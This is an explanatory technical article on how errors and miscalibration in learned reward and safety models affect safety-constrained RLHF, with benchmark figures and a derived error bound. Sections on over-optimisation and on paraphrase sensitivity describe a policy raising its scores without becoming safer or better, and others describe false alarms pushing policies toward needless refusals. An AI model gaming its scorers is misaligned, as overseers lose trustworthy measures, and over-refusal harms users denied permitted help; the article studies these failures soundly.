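# How the quality of reward and safety models affects preference-based alignment

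## How alignment under safety constraints uses learned reward and safety models

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers apply them after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, because a model that predicts text well can still give useless, false or dangerous answers. The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training produces too many answers for people to compare them all, so developers train a second model to predict people's judgments and use it to score the answers. A *reward model*, written r, scores how helpful a response is. Developers who also want the language model to meet a standard of safety train a *safety model*, written g, which gives safer responses higher scores. Many papers instead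 use a *cost model*, which is a safety model with the sign reversed. Reward and safety models only approximate people's judgments, and training pushes the language model towards responses they score highly, even when those scores are wrong.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Most later work keeps the 2022 paper's three-step procedure.

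In the first step, supervised tuning, labellers write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the developers train the model to reproduce them. The trained model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and it serves as the *reference policy* in later steps. Next, labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the rankings (about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT). The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number. In the last step, the policy answers more prompts without human labels (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

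Developers can repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons, but most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected came from supervised policies and only some from policies already trained with PPO. They therefore trained their reward model mainly on responses from supervised policies, then used it to score responses from a policy being trained with PPO.

### The Bradley-Terry model

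Comparisons become scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the difference is 1 and a person prefers the first with probability 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. To fit the reward model, developers choose parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked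 the first response and 1.31 if they picked the second.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Scores of 102 and 101 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1, and the added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. The arbitrary shift is therefore harmless for helpfulness alone, but it means we can't tell which answer is better from a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another. Researchers often recentre the scores to make them easier to read. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set the average score of their human-written reference summaries to zero. But subtracting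 one constant leaves the shifts between prompts in place, and these shifts affect whether a model meets a safety requirement such as "the average score must be at least 3".

### Optimising the policy

If training simply maximised the reward model's score, the policy could drift to strange responses on which the score means little. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

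maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy, and E_π is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, in nats. The weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

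The objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their scores differ by 0.5, either because one is better or because of a scoring error. The optimal policy then favours the higher-scoring response by 1.6 to 1 at β = 1 and by 148 to 1 at β = 0.1.

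Best-of-N sampling achieves a similar result without any training. The developer draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence from the original policy is then ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 nats for N = 16. It grows slowly with N. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to N = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

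Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It turns the exact solution around and expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that developers can compute from the comparisons and the two policies. Minimising this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The policy now acts as its own reward model, and it can still learn the wrong preferences from limited data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in methods of this type too, using GPT-4's choices in place of human judgment.

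### Proxy, gold and over-optimisation

Researchers call the learned score that training optimises the *proxy* score, and the true judgment it approximates the *gold* score. Because human judgments are expensive, experimenters often use a large reward model as the gold standard and train smaller proxy models on its labels. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with a 6-billion-parameter gold model.

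*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses essentially the same definition. The two scores can also disagree without over-optimisation. If the proxy score gains three points and the gold score gains one, training has still helped, though less than the proxy score suggests. During over-optimisation, further training does damage, but a developer who watches only the proxy score sees steady progress.

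### Separate scorers for helpfulness and safety

A single reward has to combine helpfulness and safety into one number, even when they conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a project at Peking University, separated the two from the labelling stage onwards. Its labelling scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of questions and answers built largely from prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

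Labellers in this scheme first check each question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and mark the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. Ji and colleagues give the example of a question about making methamphetamine, where a thorough answer counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. The harmlessness ranking must agree with the earlier safety labels, so every safe response ranks above every unsafe one. The labels are noisy. Labellers agree on about 82% of safety labels, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons.

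Dai and colleagues fit the reward model to the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They train their cost model, c, with a two-part loss. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss on the harmlessness rankings, arranged so that the more harmful response gets the higher cost. The second is a classification loss, which pushes the cost above zero for responses labelled unsafe and below zero for those labelled safe. They justify the combination by treating each safe or unsafe label as one more comparison, between the actual response and an imagined borderline response whose cost is exactly zero. A cost of +2 then corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the response is unsafe.

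This addition gives the cost model a meaningful zero point, at least where its labels are right and it generalises well. Comparisons alone cannot do this, because adding 3 to every cost on a prompt would leave the ranking loss unchanged. The same shift would push mildly safe responses above zero and raise the classification loss.

### The constrained objective and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot guarantee this, so they limit the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A model can meet this limit and still produce unsafe responses. For example, nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +5 average −3.1, which satisfies the stricter limit although one response in ten is unsafe.

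Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, state the problem with a margin in place of a fixed limit:

maximise E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E_π[g] − E_ref[g] ≥ b.

E_ref is the average under the reference policy, and b is the *safety margin*, the gain in average safety score that the new policy must achieve. Subtracting the reference policy's average safety score from the limit gives b, so a limit of 3 and a reference average of 1 give b = 2. Prompt-dependent shifts cancel in the margin form because they add the same amount to both averages. But the margin only measures improvement, so a policy can improve by b over a very unsafe reference policy and still be unsafe.

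To solve the problem, both groups attach a *multiplier* λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and give the policy a single combined score, r + λg, so one unit of safety counts as much as λ units of helpfulness. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ. When the policy violates the constraint, λ rises and safety gets more weight in the next updates. When the policy more than satisfies the constraint, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ by adding an amount proportional to λ times the violation, which they estimate from a running average of the cost model's outputs. With the step size of 0.04 from their later rounds, an average cost 2 above the limit raises λ from 1 to 1.08 in one update.

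Their implementation also divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier shifts the balance between the scorers without outweighing the KL penalty. Without this division, a larger λ lets the safety score move the policy further from the reference at the same β.

Huang and colleagues point out that such alternating updates need not converge and that retraining for each new λ is expensive. They compute λ beforehand. They draw responses from the reference policy, score them with both models, and find the λ that minimises

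β · E_x[ln E_ref[exp((r + λ(g − E_ref[g] − b))/β)]],

where E_x averages over prompts and the first E_ref inside the logarithm averages over responses to one prompt. This is a convex problem in a single variable, after which they train the policy only once.

The basic design remains in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm with the reward and cost models of the Safe RLHF project and caps the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the same kind of objective and addresses the convergence problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

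### Where scorer error enters

Scorer error affects this procedure through the reward, the constraint and the value of λ. A made-up example shows how these interact. A prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The risky response has a true reward of 1 and a true safety score of −1, while the cautious one has a true reward of 0 and a true safety score of +1. The example uses β = 1 and b = 0.5.

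| Scorers | λ | Probability of the cautious response | Safety gain according to the safety model | True safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exact | 1.05 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward model overrates the risky response by 0.5 | 1.30 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Safety model overrates the cautious response by 1 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An error in the reward normally makes the policy favor responses that are less helpful than they seem. In this case the constraint prevents that, and only λ changes. But real training applies one λ to all prompts. If the reward model overrates risky responses on some prompts, λ rises for every prompt. The policy still meets the constraint on average, but it can become too cautious on ordinary questions while staying too permissive on the prompts the reward model gets wrong.

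An error in the safety model changes the constraint. In the last row, the policy exactly meets the requirement according to the safety model but misses a third of the true gain. This failure does not appear in the training figures because the same faulty scores are used to check the result.

In both methods, the multiplier λ depends on the reward model and the safety model. Huang and colleagues' formula contains both r and g. Dai and colleagues' update uses only the cost model, but it averages costs over responses from a policy trained partly with the reward model. Sampling adds further error, and Huang and colleagues found that λ was too high when they drew fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins.

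## How accurate and calibrated reward and safety models are

Developers usually measure scorer error by holding back some of the human judgments, training the scorer on the rest, and counting how often its scores agree with the held-back ones. *Preference accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the response people preferred gets the better score, and guessing gives 50%. For a cost model, developers can also measure *sign accuracy*, which is the share of responses that get a cost above zero if labellers called them unsafe, or below zero if labellers called them safe.

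### The Safe RLHF scorers

Ji and colleagues trained their scorers on the smaller release of BeaverTails, which has 30,207 question-answer pairs and about as many comparisons for each of the two rankings. Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, generated the answers and was the starting point for both scorers. After training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest, the reward model had a preference accuracy of 78.13%. The cost model had a lower preference accuracy, 74.37%, but a sign accuracy of 95.62%.

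The cost model's two results are consistent because the harmlessness ranking always puts safe responses above unsafe ones. A cost model that gets the signs right therefore correctly ranks every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, so most of its ranking mistakes must be on pairs where both responses are safe or both are unsafe. If a third of the pairs were mixed and the model ranked 95% of them correctly, its accuracy on the others would be about 64%. This weakness matters in training because the constraint limits the average cost, and sign accuracy doesn't measure whether a response with a cost of −6 is safer than one with a cost of −1.

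Dai and colleagues repeated the procedure three times, with new responses and newly trained scorers in each round. They also trained a pair of scorers on a balanced mix of data from all rounds.

| Scorers | Reward model, preference accuracy | Cost model, preference accuracy | Cost model, sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 78.1% | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Second round | 75.7% | 76.1% | 84.5% |
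| Third round | 77.3% | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| All rounds combined | 74.0% | 70.4% | 85.8% |

The first row matches BeaverTails almost exactly. After that, preference accuracy barely moves, but sign accuracy drops by about ten points. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, choosing ones that had exposed weaknesses. The responses also came from a policy that had already learned to avoid many obvious harms, which probably left more borderline cases. So a figure near 85% is a better guide to a cost model's performance later in training than the first round's 95.6%.

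### Comparison with agreement between people

Dai and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments. When the researchers asked for one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 62%. The first-round reward model predicted a labeller's choice 78% of the time, more often than labellers agreed with each other.

This does not mean that the model judges helpfulness better than people do. Suppose each labeller independently picks the consensus answer with probability a. Two labellers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 69% agreement implies that a is about 81%. A scorer that always gave the consensus answer would therefore match an individual labeller about 81% of the time, or less if some pairs are harder than others. The reward model is close to that ceiling. For safety judgments, the same calculation gives a ceiling of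 79%, and the cost models reach 74% to 76%.

Sign accuracy doesn't fit this pattern. Labellers agreed on about 82% of the safety labels in the larger BeaverTails release, which implies an accuracy ceiling of about 90%, yet the first cost model reached 95.6%. The labels in the smaller release were probably more consistent, but nobody can check this directly because each pair had only one labeller.

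### From accuracy to reliability

Theoretical work usually describes a scorer by its *reliability*, ρ, the share of the variance in its scores that reflects true quality and not error. Accuracy converts to reliability if we assume that true scores and errors both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions and are independent. Take two responses to the same prompt. The difference between their learned scores then has a correlation of √ρ with the difference between their true scores. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation c have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π, so

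pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π.

A reliability of 0.8 gives an accuracy of about 85%, and a reliability of 0.5 gives 75%. Conversely, the first-round reward model's accuracy of 78% implies a reliability of about 0.60, and the cost model's 74% implies about 0.48. If so, about half of the variance in cost among responses to a prompt would be error.

Noisy human labels make this reading pessimistic. If a perfect scorer matches labellers only 81% of the time, the formula would give it a reliability of 0.68 instead of 1. If labellers' mistakes were random across pairs, the reward model's true accuracy would be about 96%, but that figure is too generous because people and models both tend to make mistakes on close calls. Shared biases can also make a model's measured accuracy higher than its true accuracy, for example if labellers favour long answers regardless of quality and the model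 learns the same habit. The available data are not enough to determine where in this wide range the true reliability lies.

The conversion also covers only responses to the same prompt, so it misses the shifts between prompts that can affect a safety constraint.

### Reward models on RewardBench 2

Benchmarks with checked answers avoid some of the label noise. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Each prompt usually comes with one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct response highest, so random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than they did on the original RewardBench.

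The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety and 84.6% on factual accuracy, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". Other leading models had a similar pattern of scores, with 88% to 97% on safety.

Those high safety scores need careful interpretation. In the safety test, as Malik and colleagues describe it, the correct response in each set declines the request and the three wrong ones comply, so a reward model that preferred every refusal would get full marks. The test therefore measures how often a reward model misses harm, but not how often it favors refusing harmless requests.

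RewardBench 2 also tests how reward models score equally good answers. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so a good reward model should score both well above any wrong answer, without strongly preferring either. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 81.2% on this test, and the best model scored about 91%. Arbitrary preferences between correct answers affect training. With a KL weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 between two correct answers makes the optimal policy favour one by more than 7 to 1, if both were equally likely before training.

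### Missed harm and false alarms in safety classifiers

Researchers have tested *guard models* far more widely than the cost models used in training. A guard model labels prompts or responses in a deployed system as safe or unsafe, the same decision a cost model expresses through the sign of its output. When a guard model misses a harm, a dangerous answer gets through, and when it raises a false alarm, a good answer is blocked. In constrained training, a cost model's missed harms make the policy look safer than it is, and its false alarms push the policy towards needless refusals.

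A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish unsafe responses that a classifier misses from safe ones it wrongly flags, which matters especially when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose 3% of a trained policy's responses are unsafe and a classifier labels 86% of both safe and unsafe responses correctly. Among 1,000 responses, it catches 26 of the 30 unsafe ones but also flags 136 safe ones, so only about one in six flags is correct.

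Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared recent guard models on responses from the Safe RLHF and BeaverTails datasets. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe responses the model catches). They measured false alarms on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the text fits each label instead of predicting a label directly.

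| Guard model | F1, Safe RLHF responses | F1, BeaverTails responses | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 87.6 | 69.8 | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.7 | 86.6 | 20% |
| WildGuard | 92.4 | 84.1 | 23% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 93.0 | 82.2 | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 raises few false alarms but misses more harm. Its F1 of 69.8 on BeaverTails means that, if all its flags were right, it caught only 54% of the unsafe responses. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard do much better on BeaverTails but wrongly flag about one in five harmless prompts. Part of the difference comes from the threshold each model uses to flag a response. Lek and colleagues also measured how well the models rank responses across all possible thresholds, and on BeaverTails Llama Guard 4 scored 89 out of 100 against WildGuard's 93, a much smaller gap than in F1. Some of the guard models' "errors" may also arise because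 their definitions of harm differ from those of the BeaverTails labellers.

Moving the threshold only helps if the scores vary enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard for text and images that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly zero or one, which leaves no useful threshold between them. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless inputs, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

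### Calibration of guard models

A scorer is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the responses it labels unsafe with 90% confidence are unsafe. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model's average confidence in a group is 95% and its accuracy is 75%, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

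Calibration affects constrained training because the Safe RLHF cost is the logarithm of the odds that a response is unsafe. A response that is safe with probability 0.75 should have a cost of −1.1. If an overconfident model estimates that probability as 0.95, the cost becomes −2.9. The negative cost still correctly marks the response as safe, but it lowers the average cost almost three times as much as it should, so the policy can meet its limit on average cost while being less safe than the limit is meant to ensure.

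Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. On samples of 2,000 responses each from BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 32% and 25%, WildGuard had 23% on both, and MD-Judge, the best model, had 11% and 9%. Many of the models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, were overconfident and made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

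Newer guards are still miscalibrated. In the 2026 comparison by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard ranked responses best overall but had an average ECE of 13.8% and a relatively high rate of wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence. Their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.8%, though other researchers have yet to confirm this. The 2024 and 2026 comparisons used different benchmarks, so their results can't be used to measure how much calibration has improved. The label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had a lower ECE than LLaDA-Guard, at 4.3%.

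The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant to make its probabilities less extreme, without changing which label scores highest. It cut the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. It helped much less when Liu and colleagues chose the constant on one dataset of prompts and applied it to others. Llama Guard 3's average calibration error on responses fell from 24% to 22%, and MD-Judge's rose from 11% to 15%. One constant can't correct a model that is overconfident on some datasets but not on others.

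Liu and colleagues also found that Llama Guard's safety verdicts depended partly on the prompt rather than the response. They gave three versions of the model an empty response, which cannot be harmful, after either a safe or an unsafe prompt. The average probability the models assigned to the response being safe was about 63% after safe prompts, but only between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones. A cost model with this fault would penalize the policy for receiving dangerous prompts, and the multiplier on the safety constraint would rise because of a cost that no answer could remove.

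### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

Held-out accuracy would be a sufficient test if more accurate scorers always produced better policies. Several experiments show that they do not.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) trained language models with reward models of differing accuracy and evaluated the results with separate, highly accurate models built for each task. The best language models came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. The paper attributes this to steadier training, based on how KL divergence changed. The evaluation models were also learned, so the finding depends on their accuracy too.

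*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses, and checked it against the results of RLHF training. It found that, among leading reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy. One possible reason is that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues saw signs of this, because scores on the original RewardBench and its successor agreed less for outside models than for reward models the team had trained itself.

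Malik and colleagues ran the most detailed of the three comparisons. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, with 16 responses per prompt from one fixed model, and scored the chosen responses on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated with their average results on these tests at 0.87, so accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among responses from a fixed policy.

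They then trained a policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with only supervised tuning, and averaged 54.1 across nine tests before PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Result with best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on the policy's own model family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
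| Three like these, but deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on a different post-trained model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but among the nine ordinary ones in the first row, a 19-point difference in accuracy had almost no effect on the result. The correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. Across all 17 models it is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the worst one. These results suggest that accuracy stops helping once it is adequate. They do not show a peak at moderate accuracy like the one in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*.

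The reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave some of the weakest results in PPO training. They were based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its pre-trained base with the policy but was trained differently afterward. The same models performed best in best-of-16 sampling, so they could judge the policy's initial responses well, and the problem appeared only when PPO changed the policy. Four other benchmark measures ranked the models similarly and also failed to predict the weak PPO results. None of the experiments measured safety separately, so it is unclear whether cost models behave the same way.

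Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's responses to a prompt affects training as well. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but separates responses by only 0.01 has perfect accuracy. At a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy would favour the better response by 1.1 to 1.

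### Responses from a changed policy

Held-out tests use responses that existing models wrote before the training run, but training moves the policy towards new responses. Dai and colleagues partly dealt with this by collecting new responses and retraining their scorers in each round. Their figures do not include the harder test of applying the first-round scorers to responses from the policy trained with them.

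Tests suggest that the accuracy of reward and safety models can vary with the model that wrote the response. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to adversarial prompts by the model that wrote them and found that WildGuard's calibration error ranged from 9% for Qwen to 37% for Koala. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so chance accounts for some of the spread. Malik and colleagues compared reward models on responses from eight language models and found that each reward model tended to favour text from the model it was built on.

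A safety model's score can depend on a response's wording as well as its author. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3's safety scores shifted when researchers paraphrased a response, and that smaller guard models were even less consistent. In an ordinary test, these shifts are noise that can raise or lower a score. But a policy in training produces many phrasings and learns to repeat those that score well, so it can improve its safety score without becoming safer.

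A scorer's accuracy can fall even if its errors stay the same size. In the Gaussian model, suppose true scores for a prompt have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1, which gives a reliability of 0.8 and an accuracy of 85%. Training then removes the worst responses and makes the rest more alike, so the variance of true scores falls to 1. Reliability drops to 0.5 and accuracy to 75%, because the errors are now larger relative to the differences in true scores.

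## Error bounds for a policy trained under a learned safety constraint

A trained policy's true safety gain can be smaller than its required margin even when the safety model shows that the margin is met, as in the earlier example with a risky and a cautious response. Huang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the difference between the measured and true gains that depends on the safety model's average error on the reference policy's responses and on how far training has moved the policy. The bound is useful for small moves, but it grows so quickly that it rules out almost nothing once the policy is several nats from the reference.

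### The dual function and the two-stage method

Huang and colleagues begin with exact scorers. They write h = g − E_ref[g] − b for the amount by which a response's safety score exceeds the required average, so a policy meets the constraint when its average h is at least zero. For a fixed multiplier λ, they add λ times the average h to the objective. The exact solution given earlier then becomes the *tilted policy*:

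π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r + λh)/β) / Z_λ(x).

Here Z_λ(x) is the rescaling term. Substituting this policy into the objective gives the *dual function*, the highest value any policy can reach at that λ. It is the earlier formula for finding λ in shorter notation:

D(λ) = β · E_x[ln E_ref[exp((r + λh)/β)]].

A policy that meets the constraint has an average h of zero or more, so the added term is never negative for any λ ≥ 0. D(λ) is therefore at least as high as the objective of every such policy. Huang and colleagues assume that some policy gains more safety than the margin requires. Under this assumption, the minimum of D, at λ*, equals the highest objective among policies that meet the constraint, and the tilted policy at λ* solves the constrained problem.

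The slope of D at λ is the tilted policy's average h, which is its safety gain minus the margin b. In the two-response example, D(λ) = ln(½e^(1 − 1.5λ) + ½e^(0.5λ)). At λ = 0, the policy picks the risky response 73% of the time. Its average safety is 0.46 below the reference policy's, which is 0.96 short of the margin, so the slope is −0.96. Raising λ lowers D until the slope reaches zero at λ = 1.05, where the policy picks the cautious response 75% of the time and exactly meets the margin.

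The curvature of D is the variance of the safety score among the tilted policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. It is positive if some responses to the same prompt differ in safety score.

Huang and colleagues' method has two stages. They first find λ* by gradient descent on D, using scored responses from the reference policy. They can reuse the same scores for other values of β and b. In the second stage, they use the combined score r + λ*g to simulate preferences between pairs of responses, then train the policy on these preferences with a DPO-like loss.

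### How the theorem measures scorer error

In practice, both stages use learned scorers, r̂ and ĝ, in place of the true r and g. Huang and colleagues measure the safety model's error on pairs of responses, y₁ and y₀, that the reference policy writes independently for the same prompt. They call the model accurate to within ε_g if

E[((ĝ(x, y₁) − ĝ(x, y₀)) − (g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₀)))²] ≤ ε_g².

The reward model's error, ε_r, is defined in the same way. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither error, even if the constant differs between prompts. If e = ĝ − g is the error on a single response, ε_g² is at least twice the average within-prompt variance of e.

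Unlike preference accuracy, this measure depends on the size of score differences. A safety model with ĝ = 2g ranks every pair correctly but doubles every difference, so a policy that gains 2 as measured by ĝ gains only 1 as measured by g. If the variance of g is 1, the model's ε_g is at least 1.4.

Huang and colleagues cite a previous result on how a scorer's error falls with more comparisons. If developers choose the scorer from a finite class of candidates by maximum likelihood, the method described earlier for fitting the Bradley-Terry model, its squared error with N independent comparisons is at most proportional to 1/N. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true scores are bounded. The error can go to zero only if the class contains a candidate with the right score differences.

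### The safety guarantee and its proof

Let π̂ be the optimal policy for the learned scorers. If the learned scorers meet the accuracy condition, then

E_π̂[g] − E_ref[g] ≥ b − (√(1/2) + √(1/2 + D₂)) · ε_g.

D₂ measures how far π̂ is from the reference policy π_ref and equals half the usual χ² divergence. Let w = π̂(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Then E_ref[w²] = 1 + 2D₂. If training leaves the policy unchanged, w = 1 everywhere and D₂ = 0.

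The proof starts from the fact that π̂ meets the constraint under the learned safety model, which means its gain under that model is at least b. Its true gain is therefore at least b minus the change in average error, E_π̂[e] − E_ref[e].

The next step removes the arbitrary shifts. For each prompt, subtract the average error under the reference policy from e and call the result ẽ. Both policies answer the same prompts, so this lowers both averages equally and leaves their difference unchanged. The true gain is therefore at least

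b − E_π̂[|ẽ|] − E_ref[|ẽ|].

Under the reference policy, the average of ẽ² is half the average squared difference between two independent errors, so it is at most ε_g²/2. An average absolute value is never larger than the square root of the average square, so E_ref[|ẽ|] ≤ ε_g/√2, which is the first term in the theorem's bracket.

The remaining average is over responses from the trained policy, where nobody has measured the safety model's error. Weighting each reference response by w turns it into an average over the reference policy, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

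E_π̂[|ẽ|] = E_ref[w|ẽ|] ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[ẽ²] ≤ √(1 + 2D₂) · ε_g/√2 = √(1/2 + D₂) · ε_g.

This is the second term and completes the proof.

The bound is looser than necessary. When the trained policy equals the reference policy, the change in error is zero, but the bound still allows a shortfall of 1.4ε_g. This is because taking absolute values discards the fact that ẽ averages to zero under the reference policy. If we keep the signs, the change in error equals E_ref[(w − 1)ẽ], and the same inequality gives a shortfall of at most √D₂ · ε_g, which is zero when the two policies are equal.

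In the earlier two-response example, the safety model overrated the cautious response by 1. The policy's gain was 0.50 by the model's scores, but its true gain was 0.33. With ε_g = 0.71 and D₂ = 0.056, the original bound guarantees only that the true gain is at least −0.53. The tighter version guarantees at least 0.33, which is exactly the true gain, because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds with equality when there are only two equally likely responses.

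### What the short form leaves out

In the main text of their paper, Huang and colleagues state the guarantee as a true gain of at least b − O(ε_g), which means the gain falls short of b by at most a constant times ε_g. That constant contains D₂, which can be very large.

We can relate E_ref[w²] to KL divergence by assuming that ln w follows a normal distribution with the same variance s² on every prompt. ln w is normal when the combined score r̂ + λĝ is normally distributed among the reference policy's responses. Under this assumption, the KL divergence is s²/2 and E_ref[w²] is e^(s²), or e^(2·KL). The multiple of ε_g in the theorem then becomes (1 + e^KL)/√2.

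| KL divergence from the reference policy | Multiple of ε_g in the theorem | Multiple in the tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 nat | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 nats | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 nats | 106 | 105 |
| 10 nats | 15,600 | 15,600 |

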